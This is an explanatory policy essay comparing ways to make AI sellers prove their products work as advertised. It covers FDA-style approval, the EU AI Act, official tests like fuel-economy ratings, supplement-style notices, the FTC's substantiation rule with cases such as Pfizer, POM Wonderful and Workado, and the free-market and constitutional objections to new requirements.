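American agencies often learn about a bad AI product from a journalist, a whistleblower, an outside researcher or a customer's complaint. AI Now objects that this leaves the hardest work to the people with the fewest resources, and that by the time an agency acts, it is often too late to remedy the harm. The FTC's budget was $430 million in 2023, compared with $7.2 billion for the FDA in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the FDA also oversees food and medical devices and the FTC also brings competition cases, but it gives some idea of how much each agency can check.

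AI Now also argues that large technology companies treat fines as a budgeted expense. A company that violates the general ban on deceptive practices for the first time may not face a fine because, as Raji and colleagues explain, the FTC has no power to impose one under that provision. The agency usually settles for an order governing the company's future conduct, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

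Private lawsuits offer only partial protection. According to Raji and colleagues, defective software had never led to a products liability verdict in the United States as of 2022, partly because courts had not settled whether software counts as a "product". A buyer who sues for breach of warranty can recover roughly what the product cost, which may be far less than the harm caused by a wrong diagnosis.

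A company that needs approval before it can sell a product earns nothing from that product while it waits, so it has a strong reason to give the agency what it asks for. AI Now finds that the FDA is most powerful at this stage, and that its power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. The long fights over drugs that failed the efficacy review support this finding.

Even so, Raji and colleagues think existing law is unusually well suited to dealing with products that don't work. A claim that an algorithm discriminates raises difficult legal questions, but when the algorithm simply fails, "suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". Consumer protection agencies, state attorneys general and disappointed buyers all have laws they can use. This seems to be a reason to use those laws before writing new ones, unless the agencies seldom use them or companies aren't deterred when they do.

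### How a rule could create tests

The 1962 law left the FDA to work out what counted as a good drug trial. The agency and the drug's maker now agree on an "end point" for each trial, the outcome that will count as success. If the outcome that matters would take too long to observe, they may accept a substitute, such as a shrinking tumor instead of a lasting remission.

AI Now thinks a similar process could suit AI because the measure of efficacy could vary with the use. A hiring tool and a program that reads X-rays would need quite different end points, and companies would have to help develop them to sell their products.

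Tutt gives examples of what an agency might demand. A self-driving car would have to show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, that it would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a rate he took from American roads in 2012. Software that screens job applicants would have to show, with the same confidence, that its selections did not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 percent. An agency could write standards like these without understanding how an algorithm works, because they concern only its results.

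Meeting Tutt's standard could be expensive. A self-driving car with exactly the permitted rate of fatal accidents would average three over 265 million miles, with about a 5 percent chance of having none. The manufacturer would therefore need about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet the standard, and more if one occurred.

Claims about common events are far easier to prove. If the program that supposedly catches 95 percent of billing errors caught all 59 errors in a random sample, the firm could say with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 95 percent of errors of that kind. If the program missed any, the firm would need a larger sample. The difficult part would be collecting errors that resemble the ones in customers' invoices. Many capability claims concern common events, so in this respect proof of efficacy can be easier than proof of safety, which often concerns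 rare disasters.

However, researchers had been running randomized trials of medicines since the 1940s, so the 1962 law mostly made drug companies use an existing method. AI Now concedes that nobody yet knows how to verify the benefits of some AI products, and says that requiring proof of efficacy could threaten those products' existence. Supporters of approval can accept that outcome by arguing that sellers shouldn't advertise that a product works if they can't show that it does. But the rule would also keep some useful products off the market because their benefits are hard to measure.

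### How far these authors go

AI Now brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether the United States needs an FDA for AI. Many of them concluded, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute takes no position on a new agency. It warns that the FDA's requirements have limited competition among drug companies, and that applicants' fees pay for much of the agency's work (about 65 percent, by one 2022 estimate).

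AI Now's most important reservation is that the FDA's method fits applications, meaning products built for a particular use, much better than the base models underneath them. An agency can check whether a program finds tumors in scans, but it can't list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and the companies that sell such models are less likely to make specific, testable claims. For base models, AI Now would start by requiring documentation, including of the training data, to inform the people who evaluate applications built on them.

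Carpenter and Ezell are even more doubtful about the most advanced models. Approval works best when everyone agrees what the product is, and a model is hard to define when its developer keeps changing it and other companies adapt and build on it. They also see deep uncertainty about which harms to test for. They do not rule out approval, but they expect regulators to need experience with other kinds of AI rules, and better evaluation methods, before it could work.

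The idea has gained at least one famous supporter since then. Shibu (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI in October 2026. Hinton is best known for warning that people could lose control of AI, and someone can share that worry without caring much whether AI products, such as accounting programs, work as advertised.

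Raji has addressed efficacy more directly. In 2025, she and two colleagues argued in *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark* that a high score on a medical licensing exam is too little evidence of how a language model will perform in a clinic, and that evaluations should use real clinical tasks. Their call for better evidence could support several kinds of rule.

### Full approval

The strictest design would require an agency's permission for every product in a broad class. The most detailed plan of this kind is *Certified Safe* (2024), which covers "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

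The process would apply to any model whose training required more than a set amount of computing. Before training began, the developer would describe the model, its expected capabilities and its security measures, and would need the agency's authorization. During training, the developer and the agency would draw up a list of requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the agency would verify the results. An approved model would come with a document stating the conditions under which the developer could deploy it. The agency would keep monitoring the model after release and could order a recall.

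The requirements in *Certified Safe* concern safety, but the same system could cover efficacy if each advertised capability were added to the list. The computing threshold would be a poor fit, though, because the amount of computing that goes into a model is little indication of whether its seller is exaggerating. A small program like Workado's would probably escape review altogether, but an agency that dropped the threshold would have to review an enormous number of products.

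The leading companies have already agreed to some internal scrutiny by outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators mainly examine risk, so a customer who wants to know whether a model can keep a company's books will learn little from them.

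### Approval for named uses

A narrower rule would require approval only where failure could do serious harm. Tutt suggests a similar approach, in which the agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and leave the great majority alone. He sees no need to worry about an algorithm that recommends films or soap. Approval could come with conditions, so that a company might sell a self-driving system for highways but not for city streets. Selling an unapproved algorithm, or using an approved one outside its conditions, could lead to penalties.

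The FDA already works this way for medical devices that contain AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before they go on sale (FDA, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), some of them might have to demonstrate competence in the clinical tasks they are meant for.

When a seller names the use, the agency knows what to test, which solves much of the measurement problem. But a company can avoid the proof requirement by describing its product as a general assistant, saying nothing about medicine or hiring, and leaving customers to discover those uses themselves. The agency could look at how people actually use the product, but it would then be holding the company responsible for a claim the company never made.

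### Declared accuracy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on companies to assess their own systems. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and also covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. The provider of a high-risk system must state the system's accuracy, and the metric used, in the instructions for customers. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a "conformity assessment", which means checking it against the Act's requirements and keeping technical documents as evidence. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body, and products such as medical devices go through the assessments that EU law already requires for them.

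Raji and colleagues singled out the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as one of the few policies that did not assume that AI works. But an amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed the Act's high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The approach avoids the long queue that full approval could create, and it gives customers and regulators a written figure they can later challenge. But a provider that assesses its own product may choose an easy test. Coverage also depends on how the product is used. A text detector sold to catch students cheating in exams could count as high-risk, while the same detector sold to check marketing copy would not. The invoice program would probably fall outside the high-risk rules too, regardless of how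 its maker advertised the 95 percent figure.

### An official test for advertised figures

American fuel economy rules address the choice of test by setting a standard one. Under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) procedures, a laboratory runs the car on rollers through fixed patterns of speeding up, cruising and stopping. Manufacturers do most of the testing, and the EPA repeats some of it. The resulting estimate goes on the window sticker of every new car. Under the FTC's guide to fuel economy advertising, a seller who advertises mileage should give the EPA estimate and display it more prominently than any figure from another test.

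Buyers can therefore compare the mileage of any two cars, and nobody has to decide whether a car's mileage is good enough to be sold. The home insulation rule works much the same way. For AI, an agency might keep a secret collection of invoices with known errors and require any firm that advertises an error-catching rate to use the rate its program achieves on that collection. The invoice firm could still sell its program without giving a figure.

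An official test has to be kept up to date, and the results companies report have to be checked. Drivers were getting fewer miles per gallon than their window stickers listed, so for 2008 models the EPA added faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather to its procedures. In 2014, Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty for overstating fuel economy, which the EPA had discovered through its own tests. An AI test would probably go out of date much faster than one for cars. It would also cover only the tasks its designers thought to include, so it would suit text detectors and transcription software better than a general-purpose assistant.

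### Notice and a disclaimer

The least demanding design comes from the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994. A company can claim that a supplement affects the structure or function of the body ("supports healthy joints") without asking the FDA first. It must have evidence that the claim is truthful, and must notify the agency within 30 days of starting to sell the product with that claim. The label must state that the claim "has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and that the product is not meant to treat or prevent any disease. To claim that its product treats arthritis, a company must get the product approved as a drug.

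If AI sellers had to file notices of their capability claims with an agency, and the agency published them, the public would have a list of those claims at almost no cost to sellers. Separating claims that require only a notice from claims that require approval may be more useful. A law could let a company say that its program "helps you prepare your accounts" after filing a notice, but require approval before the company said that the program replaces an accountant.

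The experience with supplements is discouraging. In 2012 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 127 supplements sold for weight loss or immune support. The companies' evidence generally fell short of what FDA guidance recommends, and 20 percent of the labels made disease claims that the law prohibits. The FDA could not readily tell whether companies had sent the required notices. The supplement rules do not require proof before sale, since the notice can arrive after the product goes on sale and nobody has to read the evidence behind it.

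## The case for evidence held by the seller

The FTC's substantiation rule already applies to AI products. Its supporters think that, if enforced, it can achieve most of what an approval system would at far less cost. Their argument depends on whether companies produce good evidence and use it honestly when nobody reviews it before the sale.

### The sunburn case

The rule dates from July 1972, when the FTC decided a case about Un-Burn, Pfizer's sunburn treatment. In the television advertisement, a model said that the product "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, the complaint alleged that the advertising falsely implied that well-controlled scientific tests supported these claims, but did not dispute that the claims were true.

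Pfizer had some grounds for its claims. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* recounts that the company had tested the product's safety on animals and people, had injected one ingredient into guinea pigs, and could show that doctors had used the ingredients on sunburn for at least fifty years. But before the campaign, it had never tested whether Un-Burn relieved pain when people put it on their skin.

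The commissioners adopted the broader reasonable-basis rule rather than require well-controlled tests for every such claim. They reasoned that when a seller has no reasonable basis for a claim, the buyer can't choose sensibly and bears the loss if the product fails, while rivals who compete on price or quality lose customers to that seller. In 2025 Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, applied the point about rivals to AI, saying in the FTC's announcement of the Workado settlement that misleading claims make it harder for "legitimate providers" to reach consumers.

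Requiring the seller to hold the evidence also avoids duplicated work. Former FTC official Robert Pitofsky, quoted in a speech for the FTC (Pahl, 2017), pointed out that a seller can gather evidence about a product once and give it to everybody, while buyers would each have to repeat the work for every purchase. If a thousand businesses are considering the invoice program, it makes little sense for each of them to assemble invoices with known errors. The argument is a little weaker for AI than for sunburn cream, because a developer may replace the underlying model several times a year and would have to test it again each time.

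Some lawyers doubted that Congress had authorized the rule. The 1973 note on the case argued that the sponsors of the FTC's consumer protection powers had expected an advertisement's legality to depend on whether it was true. Courts have since upheld the rule, so the objection now has little practical force.

### How much evidence is enough

The FTC set out its current list of factors in 1984, in a policy statement that it attached to its decision against Thompson Medical, the maker of a pain-relieving rub called Aspercreme. To decide what counts as a reasonable basis, the FTC considers:

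1. the type of claim
2. the product
3. the consequences if the claim is false
4. the benefits if the claim is true
5. the cost of developing the evidence
6. the amount of evidence that experts in the field believe is reasonable.

Some claims require stronger evidence than others. The Pfizer opinion allowed for claims that rest on published studies or experts' informed judgment, but scientific or medical tests may be the only reasonable basis for claims about hazardous products. The FTC decided that the company selling Aspercreme needed two well-controlled clinical trials.

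Pitofsky and two other former FTC officials explained the reasoning behind the factors in *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012). A regulator can make two mistakes, allowing a false claim or prohibiting a true one, and the right amount of evidence depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a claim would do buyers $1 million of good if true and $1 million of harm if false. Allowing it is worthwhile on average if it is more likely than not to be true. If a false claim would instead do $19 million of harm, allowing it is worthwhile only if the chance that it is true exceeds 95 percent. The FTC doesn't do this calculation, and it could rarely find the numbers, but the example shows why the same study might be enough evidence for one claim but not another. Beales, Muris and Pitofsky contrast this approach with the FDA's, which they consider less flexible.

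Evidence gathered after the advertisement runs has a limited role. The FTC may use it to decide whether to sue, to decide how broad an order to seek, and to judge evidence the seller already had. Suppose the invoice firm had tested its program on 200 invoices before advertising, and an expert objected that the sample was too small. A later test on 5,000 invoices with the same result could show that the small sample made no practical difference. A firm that had never run the first test couldn't use the later one this way.

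### Claims that cite proof

Sellers who cite evidence, as in "tests prove" or "studies show", must meet a stricter standard. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), Judge Srinivasan of the federal appeals court in Washington explained that the FTC distinguishes "efficacy claims" from "establishment claims". An efficacy claim asserts that a product works, and the FTC uses the six factors to decide how much support it needs. An establishment claim asserts that science has shown the product works, and the FTC generally doesn't apply the factors to it. If the advertisement specifies a type of evidence, the seller must have it. If the advertisement just says something like "medically proven", the seller must have enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the field.

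A benchmark score in an AI advertisement looks like a claim of the specific kind. A company that advertises 90 percent on a set of graduate science questions must have a test in which its model scored 90 percent. But a seller can cite a real result and still deceive people, as POM Wonderful did.

POM sells pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010 the company, its owners and an affiliate had spent more than $35 million on medical research and sponsored over a hundred studies. One of these followed 19 patients with narrowed arteries in the neck. In the ten who drank the juice for a year, a measure of plaque fell by up to 30 percent, while in the nine who didn't, it rose by 9 percent. Two later and larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no statistically significant difference between the juice and a placebo. POM delayed publication of the larger one and kept advertising the 30 percent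 figure, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009, without mentioning either later trial.

The POM case complicates the argument that sellers won't run good tests unless a sale depends on them. POM needed no approval to sell juice, but it paid for randomized trials anyway, then hid the unfavorable results from its customers. An approval system would have been better at preventing that, because a drug company must give the FDA full reports of its investigations before it can sell a drug. An AI developer that tries ten benchmarks and advertises only the best score does something similar, though the FTC would have to show that the omission misled buyers about the product.

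### When a claim needs a controlled trial

FTC orders often require "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The orders usually define this as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. The phrase does not by itself require a randomized trial.

POM needed randomized, controlled trials because it had advertised that its juice could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Experts testified that only such trials could establish that causal link. Random assignment makes it likely that the treated patients and the control group are alike in other respects. POM's prostate study had no control group, and all of its patients had already had surgery or other treatment, which commonly produces the improvement that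 POM credited to the juice.

POM argued that trials were too burdensome for food, partly because it is hard to disguise a fruit from trial participants. Srinivasan noted that several of POM's own trials had compared the juice with a placebo drink. He wrote that if a trial is too expensive, the seller can make a weaker claim and disclose the limits of its research. POM had called some studies "preliminary" and "promising", but the FTC found that these words did not change the overall impression its ads gave. The court agreed that POM needed at least one randomized trial before making any claim about disease, but on free speech grounds it struck down a blanket requirement for two.

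FTC lawyers had asked for an even stricter requirement that POM get the FDA's approval before making such claims. The commissioners refused and kept to a rule about the evidence POM must hold, even though they had found that the company repeatedly misrepresented its research.

By the same reasoning, an AI company advertising that its assistant "makes programmers 30 percent faster" probably needs a controlled comparison, because it is claiming the assistant causes the improvement. A company claiming that its program catches 95 percent of billing errors needs only an accurate count on suitable invoices.

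### Two AI claims under the six factors

Suppose one company advertises that its customer service program "resolves 90 percent of support requests without a person", and another advertises that its assistant "answers drug-dosing questions correctly". The six factors apply quite differently to the two claims.

| Factor | Support requests | Drug dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A measured rate for a common event | A health claim with no stated error rate, which readers may take to mean "almost always" |
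| Product | Business software whose buyer can check its own records | Advice that a nurse or parent may act on immediately |
| Consequences if false | Wasted fees and annoyed customers | An overdose or an untreated illness |
| Benefits if true | Lower costs and faster answers | Fewer dosing mistakes, and help when no pharmacist is available |
| Cost of evidence | Fairly low, since transcripts already exist | Higher, since pharmacists must prepare and grade the answers |
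| What experts would probably expect | A representative sample and a sensible definition of "resolved" | A blinded comparison with agreed answers, including difficult cases |

The company selling the support program must first decide what "resolves" means. Suppose it draws 1,000 requests at random and finds that 920 ended without a transfer to an employee. It can then be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above 90 percent. But when it contacts the customers, it learns that 140 of those 920 gave up or came back later with the same problem, so the program resolved only 780 requests, or 78 percent. A business reading the advertisement would probably take "resolves" to mean that the problem was solved, so the company needs the second count. It also needs requests from the kinds of business it is advertising to, since a program that tracks parcels well may handle insurance disputes badly.

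A careful internal study like this would probably be a reasonable basis for the claim. If it were somewhat wrong, buyers would lose money, but they could find the problem in their own records and cancel.

The dosing company has to rule out rare errors. If its assistant made no dangerous mistakes on about 3,000 randomly chosen questions, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. But at that rate, an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a month would give 100 dangerous answers. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 questions without a dangerous mistake. A good average could also hide a problem with infants or patients with kidney disease, so each of these groups would need its own sample. Pharmacists should write the correct answers before they see the assistant's, and the graders shouldn't know which answers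 came from the software.

Two of the factors favor leniency toward the dosing claim. Good dosing advice is valuable, and the evidence is expensive, so too strict a standard could keep a useful product from the people who need it. But the possible harm outweighs both factors. In 1963, nine years before Pfizer, the FTC was already leaning toward requiring sellers to investigate claims that could injure people, in a case about a swimming aid advertised as "unsinkable". The FTC has required competent and reliable scientific evidence for health-related claims about efficacy and safety, according to *Ingredient Testing for Food and Supplement Advertising Claims* (2010).

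The dosing company probably wouldn't need a randomized trial to claim that its answers are correct, because that claim is about the answers, not patients' health. If it advertised that hospitals using the assistant poison fewer patients, it would be claiming a causal effect, and POM's case suggests it would need a controlled trial. It could also make the weaker claim that the assistant "helps pharmacists look up dosing information", which requires much less evidence but is less likely to persuade a parent to rely on the assistant.

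### What the FTC has said about tests for AI

The FTC's most detailed statements on AI evidence are in settlements with individual companies. Its *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, requires "competent and reliable testing" to support any claim about accuracy or lack of bias. The company must record the methods and results of each test, where the images came from, how many different people they showed, and whether anyone altered the angle or lighting.

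The FTC's *Decision and Order* for Workado, issued in August 2025, requires the company to document much of what goes into a good evaluation: why it chose its methods and metrics, how it kept training data out of the test, and why the test data suit the way customers are expected to use the product. A company that kept such records honestly would have trouble testing a detector on academic essays and then selling it for use on marketing copy. Workado must also have sufficiently recent evidence each time it repeats a claim, so an old test might not support a claim about an updated model.

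Neither order names a benchmark, a minimum sample size or an acceptable margin of error. Both refer to methods that experts generally accept, which works well in cardiology, where the FTC could call researchers who agreed on the need for trials. AI evaluation is a much younger field, and experts may not agree on what makes a good test of a customer service program. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), written for the law firm's clients, describes the standards for AI performance evidence as "still being developed". *The case against new requirements* covers the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy.

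### Evidence the public doesn't see

A buyer normally cannot find out what evidence a seller holds. The FTC requests that evidence privately and rarely announces an investigation before finishing it. The 1984 statement justified this by saying that the public could contribute little or nothing, since the only question was what evidence the advertiser held. That reasoning is weak for AI, because outside researchers can often run a product themselves and notice flaws in a company's test.

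The FTC came close to requiring Workado to publish information about its evidence. The agency's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement about the supporting evidence on Workado's website within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although its definitions still refer to a provision on public statements. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the second also wanted Workado to disclose its detector's efficacy online. The FTC declined, saying that the order already required Workado to have adequate evidence and keep it.

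In the 1970s the FTC used a more public method called "rounds". It announced an inquiry and sent much the same demand for evidence to many companies in one industry, or to companies in different industries that made the same kind of claim. It gave up rounds in 1984 because they were expensive for everyone and led to little or no more enforcement than individual investigations.

Rounds could suit AI better, since many companies make similar claims and nobody is sure what evidence they have. If the FTC asked twenty sellers of customer service programs how they measure "resolved", it would learn which tests are practical and which companies have no tests, and it could publish a summary that helped the whole industry. The old rounds failed as a way to find cases to bring, but the 1984 statement did not address what they might teach buyers or honest sellers. Congress has given the FTC the power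 to demand written reports from companies, and the agency recently used it to study AI partnerships and investments. Trade secrets and confidential business information would limit what it could publish. A round on one narrow type of claim seems worth trying, while a demand to every AI company about every claim would probably repeat the problems of the 1970s.

### Learning the standard from a case

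The six factors have no fixed weights. The 1973 note on Pfizer objected that an advertiser and the FTC could each go through all the factors carefully and reach opposite conclusions. In later orders, the FTC required two trials for claims that one pain reliever worked better than another, one trial from Reebok in 2011, and only competent and reliable scientific evidence from Tropicana in 2005. In POM's case, experts thought the heart disease claims needed two trials, while one could be enough for claims about the other two conditions. Arnold & Porter (2011), advising companies on health claims, described the burden on them as an open question.

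Settlements are a weak guide to how much evidence a seller needs. Srinivasan gave little weight to earlier settlements that had required two trials, because the FTC had entered them without litigating the cases or explaining its reasoning. The Workado and IntelliVision orders, which are also settlements, bind only those companies, and another seller can't tell from them how large a test it needs.

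The uncertainty comes partly from having a standard that can adapt. If the FTC had prescribed a test for chatbots in 2023, companies might still be running it on products that now do different work. But the agency could reduce the uncertainty without prescribing a test, by publishing worked examples of the evidence it would accept for common claims. Until it does, a cautious company that can't tell whether its evidence is good enough may drop a true claim that a careless company would still make.

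### Nobody checks first

Under the substantiation rule, only the seller has to check a claim before buyers rely on it. POM's deceptive advertisements ran from 2003 to 2010. The FTC filed its complaint in September 2010 and ruled in January 2013, and the appeals court upheld most of that decision in January 2015. An AI product could go through many versions in that time. Thompson Medical's case produced a record of more than 6,500 pages, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Thompson Medical Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1986).

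The rule gives executives a personal reason to ask for evidence. POM's former president argued that the FTC's order shouldn't apply to him because one of the owners had the final say on advertisements. The court disagreed, since he had taken part in the advertising and had the authority to decide which advertisements ran. Because the FTC sought only an order governing future conduct, it didn't have to prove that he knew the advertisements were misleading, but it also collected no money from him or the company in that case.

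A late check is tolerable for the support program, because the buyer has lost some fees and a refund would repair most of the damage. With the dosing assistant, a patient may already have taken the wrong dose by the time anyone asks to see the company's tests, and a refund would not remedy that. Under the six factors, the dosing company needs much stronger evidence, but nobody else has to read it before the first patient relies on the answer. For such claims, supporters of approval have the better argument, unless companies are so afraid of being caught that they run proper tests anyway. A company that never expects the FTC to ask for its evidence has little reason to pay for a 30,000-question test.

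## The case against new requirements

Opponents of new requirements think existing law can deal with false AI claims, and that a new rule would cost buyers more than it saved them. Free-market groups mostly object to making companies ask permission, and some also want the FTC to accept weaker evidence than it does now. Civil liberties groups worry more about officials deciding what an AI system may say.

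### Waiting for permission

Critics often attack Tutt's phrase, "an FDA for algorithms". Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who associated such an agency with "technological stagnation", start from a general view that Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". It holds that people should be free to try a new technology unless there is strong evidence that it will do serious harm, and that courts and agencies should deal with problems as they arise. On this view, an approval rule wrongly puts the burden of proof on developers.

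The objection is stronger for AI than for drugs because AI products change so often. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so a company can prove that it works and then sell it for years on the same evidence. If each version of the invoice program needed its own application, and the agency took the 180 days that drug law allows, customers would never have a version less than six months old. A rule meant to stop a firm from selling a 90 percent program as a 95 percent one could also keep a 97 percent program off the market. Few buyers would notice the loss, because they would never have seen the better program. Economists have argued over the same kind of loss in medicine since Sam Peltzman estimated it in 1973.

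Supporters of approval reply that firms need not apply again for every new version. In 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. An AI agency could similarly require the invoice firm to rerun an agreed test on each version and apply again only if the result fell below the approved figure. However, a new product would still have to wait for its first approval, and the arrangement depends on having an agreed test.

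Free-market groups make a related complaint about state laws. In R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), Thierer and Spence Purnell wrote that more than 1,800 AI-related laws were pending in the United States, most of them at the state level. A company generally can't build fifty versions of one chatbot, so it has to follow the rules of the strictest large state, and the expense discourages startups. This is a good argument for a single national rule but not against requiring proof, since a federal proof requirement could be as uniform as the one for drugs.

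### Large companies and small ones

Requiring approval may also favor large companies. Suppose an application costs $2 million, including the tests. A company with a million customers can recover that by charging each $2, while a company with 10,000 customers would have to charge each $200. A large company might accept a burdensome rule, or even ask for one, because it would hurt smaller rivals more.

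Opponents found support for this suspicion in 2023, when some leading AI companies asked for licensing. Altman made his proposal to the Senate in May, and later that month Microsoft published a plan that backed licenses for the most capable models. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By September 2026 AI companies were asking for more safety regulation, along with exemptions from antitrust law so that they could agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, doubted their sincerity. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson also thought it too early for new laws. If existing law proved inadequate, Ferguson said,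 the government shouldn't listen only to the established companies about how to regulate them.

The licensing proposals and the recent requests concern safety and would not make a company prove that its product works as advertised. A company's motive for supporting a rule is also weak evidence of whether the rule is good. The point about cost is more serious, and even AI Now concedes it for drugs. Lower application fees for small firms would help only a little, because most of the expense comes from producing the evidence.

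But a simple claim like the invoice firm's is fairly cheap to test. A small firm with a good product might even gain from an official test, because buyers who have never heard of the firm have little other reason to believe its figures. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, since small, little-known companies can also advertise a detector as 98 percent accurate.

### Buyers who test for themselves

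Opponents can argue that buyers don't need proof before sale to judge AI products, because software is easier to try out than almost anything else. A business can run the invoice program for a month alongside the clerk who already checks its invoices, then compare the results. The trial would show how the program handles the business's own suppliers and errors, which a government test on somebody else's invoices would not. If the program does badly, the business can cancel. Rivals and reviewers also have reasons to publicize failures.

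This is persuasive only for products whose mistakes people soon notice, not for text detectors or dosing assistants. It doesn't help a job applicant whom an employer's software has misjudged, and it brings back the duplicated testing that the substantiation rule was meant to avoid.

Another objection is that strict proof requirements deprive buyers of useful information. Abbott (2014) gives the example of Kellogg's All-Bran in *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. In 1984 Kellogg began advertising that the cereal might reduce the risk of certain cancers. Its evidence came mainly from studies comparing the diets and health of large populations, not from trials. The FDA threatened to seize the cereal as an unapproved drug, but backed off when the FTC and the National Cancer Institute defended the company. Other cereal makers then started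 advertising the fiber in their own products. Claims linking diet to heart disease rose from under 2 percent of advertising in 1984 to over 8 percent in 1989, and people began cutting down on fat more quickly.

Abbott thinks the FTC later forgot this lesson. In 2010 it settled with two companies on terms that required two clinical trials for certain health claims. One settlement, with Nestlé, also required FDA approval for some claims. Kellogg couldn't have run its campaign under rules like these. Abbott wanted the FTC to stop requiring clinical studies as substantiation and stop giving other agencies a say over advertising claims.

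All-Bran is a weaker example than it looks. Two large trials published in 2000 found that people who ate more fiber, including wheat bran cereal in one trial, were no less likely to redevelop the growths that can turn into colon cancer. Population studies still tend to favor fiber, so Kellogg may have been right, but the trials show why the kind of evidence matters. All-Bran is also a weak argument against the substantiation rule, because the rule allowed the campaign. Kellogg had evidence, the claim could do a lot of good if true, and eating bran was unlikely to hurt anybody if the claim was false. The FTC's factors also favor a cheap and harmless AI product.

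### The AI Action Plan and the Rytr order

The free-market view became federal policy in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), written for a law firm's clients, quotes the plan's instructions to the FTC. The agency had to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure they did not advance legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also had to review its final orders, including settlements, and seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

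The FTC canceled its order against Rytr that December. Rytr sold a writing tool that could generate many kinds of text, including customer reviews. In 2024, under a different chair, the FTC had alleged that Rytr was giving its users the means to deceive people, and that the review feature was itself unfair because it could produce many reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, writing that the FTC's approach "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

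Under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC concluded that the complaint against Rytr had never described a violation of the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had written deceptive marketing, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that subscribers would use the tool to break the law. The FTC reasoned that an order without a violation burdened innovation and did not benefit the public.

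The Rytr dispute was about misuse, and nobody accused the company of exaggerating what its tool could do. The tool wrote reviews, as advertised, and the people at risk were shoppers who might later read a fake one. If the FTC had asked for evidence that the product worked, Rytr could have generated a review immediately. A rule requiring proof of efficacy would not have affected the company, so someone can welcome the cancellation and still want AI sellers to prove their claims.

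The FTC has kept pursuing false capability claims. It gave final approval to the Workado order in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan came out, and *What the enforcement record shows* covers the cases since. DiResta describes a "dual approach", in which the agency leaves the technology alone and punishes deception about it. A company ordered to run expensive tests could still use the plan's wording later to argue that the order unduly burdens innovation. The Workado order suggests that the current FTC doesn't see a duty to hold evidence as such a burden.

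### How far the Constitution protects advertising

Some opponents also argue that new requirements would violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court gives "commercial speech", which includes most advertising, less protection than political speech, but still protects it because buyers need information to choose well.

The main test comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about a New York rule that banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity. A court asks:

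1. whether the advertising concerns something lawful and is not misleading
2. whether the government has a substantial interest in restricting it
3. whether the restriction directly advances that interest
4. whether the restriction goes no further than necessary.

The government can ban advertising that fails the first step. To restrict advertising that passes, it must satisfy the other three. New York had a good reason to save energy, but it lost at the last step because its ban also covered advertisements for efficient equipment that would have helped save energy. Later decisions relaxed that step somewhat, requiring a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose rather than the mildest possible restriction.

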